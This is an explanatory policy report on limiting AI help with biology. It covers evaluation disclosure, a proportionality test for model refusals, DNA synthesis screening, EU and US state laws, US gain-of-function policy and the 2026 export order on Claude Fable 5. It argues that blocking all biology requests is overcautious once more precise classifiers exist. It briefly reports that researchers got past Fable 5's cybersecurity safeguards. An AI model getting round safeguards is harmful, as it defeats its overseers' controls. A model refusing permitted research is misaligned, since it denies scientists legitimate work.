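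### Comparing the options

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's innovation department (ISED), recommends openness by default, with different levels of detail for the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the developer that has to fix a problem. The table compares four ways of publishing a test that contains dangerous material.

| Option | What outsiders can verify | What a malicious reader gains |
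|---|---|---|
| Full publication | The questions, the marking and the result, and they can repeat the test if they have access to the model | Dangerous questions and answers, and a guide to where models help most |
| Redaction | The design, sample size, comparisons and statistics, but not the quality of the hidden questions | Few details, but some idea of which subjects matter |
| Staged disclosure to vetted reviewers | Reviewers can check everything they receive; the public can check who they are and what they concluded | Nothing directly, unless a reviewer leaks |
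| Secrecy | Nothing, or only that a developer has announced a verdict | Very little, though visible secrecy can suggest that something valuable exists |

Full publication is best for tests built on harmless tasks, once evaluators no longer need to keep the questions secret. For dangerous material, redaction and staged disclosure work better together than alone. The public sees the statistics, while a few specialists see the withheld questions and judge whether they support the conclusion. Those specialists must be free to disagree in public, because otherwise their approval adds little to the developer's own claims.

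The risk of a leak also grows with the number of reviewers. If each reviewer had a hypothetical 0.5% chance of leaking the material, the chance of at least one leak would be about 10% with 20 reviewers and about 63% with 200. A small group can check an AI evaluation, but hundreds of laboratories might need the details of a pathogen to prepare for it. This is one reason staged disclosure suits AI evaluations better than it suited the bird flu papers.

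Evaluators can also report that a weakness exists without identifying it. Marshall and colleagues reported that even the strictest models handled one topic badly, but did not name the topic. A malicious reader can learn from their scores which models refuse least, but anyone could discover that by trying a few. Governments have not agreed on what evaluators should publish, and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes what they should share as an open question.

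### The case against secrecy

Many scientists object that secrecy slows defence. Vaccine developers and DNA suppliers can't prepare for a danger nobody will describe to them, and the person who could solve a problem may not be on a list of trusted experts. In 2012, flu researchers argued that laboratories in countries with H5N1 outbreaks needed to know which mutations to look for.

Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to correct. Rodriguez and colleagues could correct the first explanation of Active Site's cloning failures only because they had access to more than the published success rates. STREAM warns of deliberate deception as well, citing Volkswagen's manipulated emissions tests and the drug company Merck, which obscured evidence of heart risks from its painkiller Vioxx. An AI developer could similarly hide a bad result by calling it too hazardous to publish, or exaggerate a model's danger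 to make it seem more powerful.

Supporters of limits on publication reply that most criticism of developers doesn't require dangerous details. Outsiders can challenge a missing control group, a small sample or a threshold that was changed after the test without seeing the questions about weapons. Defenders who need more detail can ask for it privately. Withholding a detail can also be reversed later, unlike publishing it.

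The reply is convincing for test questions but weaker for knowledge that defenders need quickly. Private sharing helps defenders only if it keeps pace with an outbreak and reaches laboratories outside rich countries. In 2012 it was too slow and did not reach those laboratories. The reply also depends on developers redacting for the reasons they give. Developers could make this easier to check by labeling each redaction as a hazard, a test they want to reuse or a business secret, and letting an outside reviewer confirm the label.

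## Who sets the limits and when they are proportionate

Companies have set most of the limits on AI help with biology, and they don't have to show anyone that a limit is fair. Governments often do, because courts in Germany, Canada and the European Union, among others, apply a proportionality test when a government restricts people's freedom. Anyone can apply the same test to a company's limits on a model, although no court would enforce the result.

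### The proportionality test

A measure has to meet four conditions:

- Legitimate aim: it pursues a goal important enough to justify restricting people.
- Suitability: it helps to achieve that goal.
- Necessity: no less restrictive measure would achieve the goal as well.
- Balance: its benefit outweighs its cost.

Hardly anyone disputes that preventing a biological attack is a legitimate aim, so disagreements concern the other conditions for proportionality. The precautionary rule covers suitability and balance, because a restriction that removes no risk can never justify the burden it imposes. But the rule is applied to one restriction at a time, so a restriction can pass even when a better one is available.

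The table shows this with invented figures. As in the earlier example, an unrestricted model adds $1 billion of expected loss a year.

| Invented measure | Risk removed | Harm prevented | Cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block a narrow list of dangerous requests | 40% | $400 million | $20 million | $380 million |
| Block all biology | 50% | $500 million | $200 million | $300 million |
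| Block the narrow list for everyone, and open other sensitive work only to verified researchers | 48% | $480 million | $60 million | $420 million |

Blocking all biology passes the precautionary rule because it prevents more harm than it costs. Compared with the narrow list, however, it prevents $100 million more harm but costs $180 million more. The narrow list prevents less harm, so it doesn't strictly make the full block unnecessary. The full block fails on balance if it is compared with the next-best measure, not with having no limits.

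The ranking depends on the expected loss. If it were ten times as large, blocking all biology would have a net benefit of $4.8 billion, just ahead of trusted access at $4.74 billion and well ahead of the narrow list at $3.98 billion. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is much more likely can therefore reasonably favour the full block.

### Limits on what a model answers

Anthropic came close to a full block when it launched Claude Fable 5. The best argument that this was necessary was that the company had no precise classifier it trusted. That argument stopped applying in August 2026, when Anthropic released a more precise one. If the new classifier stops dangerous requests about as well as the old one, keeping the old one after that would have been unnecessary, but outsiders can't confirm that it does without a published miss rate. A full block is therefore easiest to justify for a short period,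 while the developer builds something more precise.

A narrow list of prohibited requests passes the proportionality test most easily, because it places little burden on honest users and it is hard to think of a milder measure that would protect as well. It is weakest on suitability, which is whether a measure achieves its aim, since attackers can ask for help that isn't on the list or use an open-weight model.

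Trusted access is for the work in between, such as much of virology. It is less restrictive than a full block, but the burden falls mainly on honest scientists whom the developer turns away or never considers. A government that licensed access would normally have to explain refusals and allow appeals. OpenAI's contract for its mainline biology tier, by contrast, lets it end access at its own discretion. An independent appeal would make such schemes more proportionate without making them less safe.

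### Synthesis screening

Synthesis screening is the main alternative to limits on information. Many laboratories buy DNA made to order, and someone who wanted to build a virus from its genetic sequence would probably have to do the same. Suppliers that screen check who the customer is and compare each order with sequences from dangerous organisms and toxins. If an order matches, a specialist may ask what it is for before the supplier decides whether to fill it.

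Screening DNA orders works whichever AI model the customer used, including an open-weight model with its safeguards removed. It also puts little burden on most biologists, who never order anything that needs further review. An order for the DNA of a dangerous virus has fewer innocent explanations than a question about how the virus spreads.

Screening does not stop every attacker. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) describes the RAND report on AI and biological weapons, which sorts attackers into six types. Cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker with little training, but a state programme can mostly get round these barriers and has to be deterred. Owens adds that RAND counts public health preparedness as part of that deterrence. Screening also does not stop someone who takes a pathogen from nature or an employer's freezer,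 or who makes a chemical weapon. Researchers found that screening tools did not reliably catch some AI-designed sequences, though they later patched the gap.

The most serious weakness is a supplier that doesn't screen. Suppose 19 of 20 suppliers screen and each catches 95% of dangerous orders. An attacker who chose a supplier at random would succeed about 10% of the time, but one who knew which supplier didn't screen would succeed every time. Screening therefore protects much better when every supplier has to do it.

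US rules are narrower and apply to people who spend federal research money. According to Harvard Medical School, which tracks the rules for its researchers, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidance on a new national screening policy on 13 November 2026. By 13 July 2027, researchers with federal funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from "Adherent Suppliers". By 11 October 2027, they must do the same for benchtop machines that make DNA and RNA. Until then, an earlier policy applies. Since April 2025 it has covered sequences of at least 200 base pairs (the paired letters of DNA's code), and in October 2026 the minimum dropped to 50.

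A condition on federal grants doesn't bind an attacker who uses private money. The rule may still help indirectly, because suppliers that want university customers have a reason to screen orders, and many may then screen everyone's. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reported that in June 2026 technology executives and scientists, including OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei, asked lawmakers to make screening and record-keeping mandatory. The proposal is sound, though their companies would bear little of the cost. A universal rule would restrict more people than the present one but would be more proportionate, because it would close the route an attacker is most likely to use.

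Good screening also weakens the case for limits on models. If screening halved the risk in the invented example, the narrow list and trusted access would each have a net benefit of $180 million, compared with only $50 million for blocking all biology. This assumes that the model doesn't help attackers evade screening. RAND's analysts warn that several defences weaken if the United States acts alone, and that the hardest would take more than four years to build.

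### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The European Union has the broadest binding rules on biological risk from AI models. The EU AI Act requires companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models, which it classifies as having "systemic risk", to assess and reduce that risk. The European Commission's AI Office supervises these companies, and the Commission can fine them up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

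The Act is general, so a Code of Practice published in July 2025 fills in the detail. ASIS International's *EU Commission Releases Security Requirements for Advanced General-Purpose AI Providers* notes that the systemic risks the Code addresses include lower barriers to chemical or biological weapons. Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies can rely on its safety and security chapter to show that they comply with the Act, according to the European Commission (2025). The Commission also uses the Code to help judge companies that comply in other ways.

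In practice companies still choose their own tests and thresholds. In its October 2026 critique, GovAI identified three resulting problems:

- Regulators can't easily compare companies' biological evaluations, because the methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. OpenAI and Anthropic, for instance, have used baselines from different years.
- Evaluations mostly cover the public version of a model and pay less consistent attention to trusted access. Yet the version for verified users, such as GPT-Rosalind, may have fewer safeguards.
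- Regulators see little of how companies monitor and respond to biological risks before and after release. Better monitoring might have caught the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's biology classifiers sooner.

GovAI made nine recommendations. Its priorities include a standard format for reporting uplift, a process for reporting biological incidents, and a named response for each capability threshold. Named responses would do the most to keep limits proportionate, because a company would have to commit to a safeguard before it knew which models the safeguard would restrict. A standard format could keep companies running tests that every model passes, because tests in this field become outdated quickly. Some of the recommendations depend on the AI Office issuing new guidance or revising the Code.

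The AI Office has started to commission its own tests. SecureBio (2026) announced in February that the Office had chosen it to develop biological threat evaluations as part of a consortium led by the research organisation FAR.AI. GovAI, a critic of the system, is also a contractor to it through the same consortium. Tests run by a regulator would make comparisons easier regardless of what companies choose to report.

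Biological AI tools may fall outside these rules altogether. Tech Policy Press points out that although the Act includes concerns about models trained on biological sequences, the Commission's guidelines define general-purpose models partly by the computing power used to train them. Another criterion in the guidelines is the ability to generate language, images or video. A tool that designs proteins or genomes could fail to meet that definition however dangerous its designs were. This is a serious gap in the rules' suitability, since few such tools have any safeguards.

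### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

In the United States, the binding rules for developers of general-purpose models come from states. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to follow what they publish. Expert-level help with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon counts as such a risk if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. These developers must also summarise their assessment when they release a new model, and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. They can be liable for up to $1 million per violation.

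SB 53 does not count harm from information that is already public in a substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model. This exclusion puts a version of marginal risk into law, and it has the same difficulty with public facts that are scattered and hard to assemble.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, closely follows California's law and takes effect in January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. Neither law specifies how much uplift is too much or requires developers to block any particular request. Both laws restrict very little, so they easily pass the test of necessity, but a developer could comply fully and still release a dangerous model.

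Congress could override parts of such laws. In June 2026 the law firm Pillsbury described a bipartisan discussion draft that would create federal rules for AI and temporarily displace certain state laws.

### Federal policy on dangerous biological research

The US government controls dangerous biology mainly through research funding. Its July 2026 policy bans federal money for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which makes a biological agent more harmful in any of seven ways, such as helping it spread more easily or resist treatment, and could have serious consequences for society. A single independent body must first review any project that might lead to such a result, normally within 90 days. Scientists who fail to report an unexpected dangerous result can lose federal funding for up to five years.

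The policy treats computer work much more lightly. The US Government says it does not prohibit purely computational research, even to design new forms of biological agents, unless the work involves a foreign country, institution or person "of concern". The ban applies once a researcher proposes to make the agent. The limit therefore falls where a design becomes physical work, as people who favour controls on skills and materials would recommend. A White House office will convene a group to monitor developments in AI and biology. Extending the ban to all privately funded research would require a new law.

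Scientists have objected to both the policy's breadth and its wording. According to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the American Society for Microbiology said that shutting down the research the policy describes would make it harder to respond to outbreaks. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) notes that even some supporters of tighter regulation feared that vague language would complicate the rules. The vagueness comes partly from a deliberate shift from the pathogen lists of earlier policies, which are easy to apply but miss anything new, to a judgement of risk. A scientist who can't tell whether the ban covers an experiment may drop it to be safe, so research that is still allowed may be lost too.

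The policy was still not fully in force at the start of December 2026. Agencies had until 17 November to issue guidance, but in mid-November Harvard Medical School was still telling institutions to watch for it. NIH had paused projects it had flagged as potentially dangerous, and they were to stay paused until it set its own requirements. Research institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their review committees. A pause is a cautious response to uncertainty, but it becomes harder to justify the longer scientists wait for the rules.

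### The June 2026 export controls

The US government has directly restricted access to a general-purpose model at least once, mainly for reasons that had little to do with biology. On 12 June 2026, three days after Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 launched, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

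Export controls can restrict information as well as goods. Under US rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as a "deemed export". The order therefore covered foreigners living in the country and Anthropic's foreign staff. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The government's letter gave no details of its concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic later traced the order to a report in which Amazon researchers got past some of Fable's cybersecurity safeguards, and CyberScoop reported the same origin. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic launches Claude Science for pharma researchers* mentions biological and chemical weapons only as examples of what the safeguards are meant to prevent. There is no public sign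 that a biological finding prompted the order.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models could find the same software flaws. Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the reported technique, which also made the model flag harmless coding requests more often. The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day. According to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026), Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for future models. The Commerce Department kept the power to reimpose the controls.

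On Anthropic's account, the order does badly on every condition except its aim. It removed little risk if other models could do the same, and the company fixed the problem with a classifier, which was much less restrictive than cutting off every user for almost three weeks. However, Anthropic is an interested party, and the government may have had evidence it did not share. The lack of published reasons is itself a fault, because outsiders cannot judge whether a restriction is necessary without knowing its purpose.

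Export controls would also be an awkward tool for biological risk. They sort people by nationality, a poor guide to whether someone is dangerous. The FBI's suspect in the 2001 anthrax letters, for example, worked for the US Army. US export rules also generally exempt information that is already public, so they can cover a closed model but usually not one whose weights anyone can download. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers saw the episode as proof that Washington had a "kill switch" over tools Europeans rely on, which may push foreign laboratories towards open-weight models.

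### Whether limits should stay voluntary

Apart from such orders, federal oversight of models depends mostly on developers' cooperation. CAISI, the government's centre for AI standards, tests models for biological, chemical and cyber risks before release under voluntary agreements (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). An executive order of 2 June 2026 invites developers to give the government early access to certain models. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* explains that agencies will test models' cyber capabilities to decide which ones the order covers. A model that is dangerous in biology but ordinary at hacking might not be covered. *AI Security Order Acknowledges Risks, But Stops Short of Regulating Industry* adds that the order cannot be read as authorising a mandatory scheme.

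None of these federal measures requires a developer to test a model for biological risk before releasing it. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, wants that to change. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) quotes him as saying the public needs to know that the most powerful models "are being reviewed for high-end national security risks". It also cites researchers from several universities who found that developers of biological AI tools often skip basic safety assessments that other life scientists have to complete. Under a voluntary system, a developer that tests carefully bears costs that a careless competitor avoids.

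Opponents fear that mandatory testing would entrench the largest companies. The Active Site laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, which is less than 0.4% of a company's annual revenue if it takes in $500 million but 19% if it takes in $10 million. SB 53 avoids much of this problem by putting its main duties on large companies, but a small laboratory can also build a dangerous biological tool. A rule based on what a model can do would cover that laboratory, and public funding for the tests would keep the rule from driving it out of business.

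Another fear is that mandates would burden research, but whether they would depends on what the law requires. Making developers block virology questions would burden every virologist. The review Inglesby demands would instead make developers test a model before release, so the microbiologists' objections to the federal research policy would not apply to it.

The voluntary system is also not entirely voluntary. In June 2026 OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners because the government asked it to, and Altman said publicly that the process wasn't quite "optimal". Such an informal request has no published criteria and gives the company nothing to appeal. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants this done under a law with a transparent process. Such a law would restrain officials as well as developers, which is a good reason for even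 people who distrust regulation to support it.

### The First Amendment question

The US First Amendment limits how the government can restrict speech, but it doesn't bind private companies. Anthropic can therefore choose to refuse a biology question, but a law that forced it to refuse would raise a constitutional issue. When a law restricts speech because of its content, courts usually require the government to show a compelling interest and to use the least restrictive means. The second requirement is close to the necessity condition, and a legal ban on answering all biology questions would almost certainly fail it.

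Courts have not clearly settled whether a model's answers are speech. In a 2025 case against the chatbot company Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold at that stage that they were. Even if a company has no speech right in its model's answers, its users may have a right to receive information. The government persuaded a judge to temporarily block *The Progressive*'s article on the hydrogen bomb, but it relied on a statute about nuclear secrets that has no counterpart in biology.

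Congress has made it a crime to teach someone to make a weapon of mass destruction, but only if the teacher intends the instruction to be used for a violent federal crime or knows that the learner intends to use it for one. A developer whose model answers millions of strangers seldom has that intent or knowledge. A law against helping anyone with the most dangerous tasks would therefore have to apply regardless of the helper's intent or knowledge, and it would be more likely to survive a court challenge if it covered fewer tasks.

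Laws that require reports raise a different problem because they compel companies to speak. In 2024 a federal appeals court sided with the social media company X against part of a California law that required platforms to report how they handled categories such as hate speech. Developers could make a similar argument against SB 53, though a requirement to report facts about a safety test is easier to defend than a requirement to give an opinion on a political controversy. Synthesis screening avoids most of these difficulties because it regulates the sale of a product.

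### Which measures pass under each position

The three positions on restriction lead to different results under the same test because they start from different estimates of the risk and of how much a model adds to it.

| Measure | Restrict as a precaution | Control skills and materials | Give access according to who is asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block all biology requests | Passes for a short time, if the developer can't rule out serious help and has no better classifier | Fails on suitability and balance | Fails on necessity, once verification is available |
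| Block a narrow list | Passes, but may not be enough | Passes only if it costs researchers almost nothing | Passes, even for verified users |
| Trusted access | Passes if vetting and monitoring are strong | Mostly fails, except where a model replaces rare skill | Passes if small and foreign laboratories can qualify |
| Mandatory synthesis screening | Passes, as an addition to limits on models | Passes, as the main safeguard | Passes, since it also checks the customer |

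People who take the precautionary view estimate a high expected loss, so they can find that the benefits of even a burdensome measure outweigh its burdens. The measure must still be necessary, so a full block is proportionate only until a more precise measure exists. People who emphasize skills and materials think a full block imposes a large burden for almost no benefit. They could accept trusted access for AI agents that do skilled work themselves, because limiting such an agent limits a skill.

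Supporters of trusted access have the most to prove in practice, because the measure is proportionate only if a developer's vetting can distinguish honest scientists from dangerous ones better than a classifier can. No company has published evidence of how often its vetting fails.
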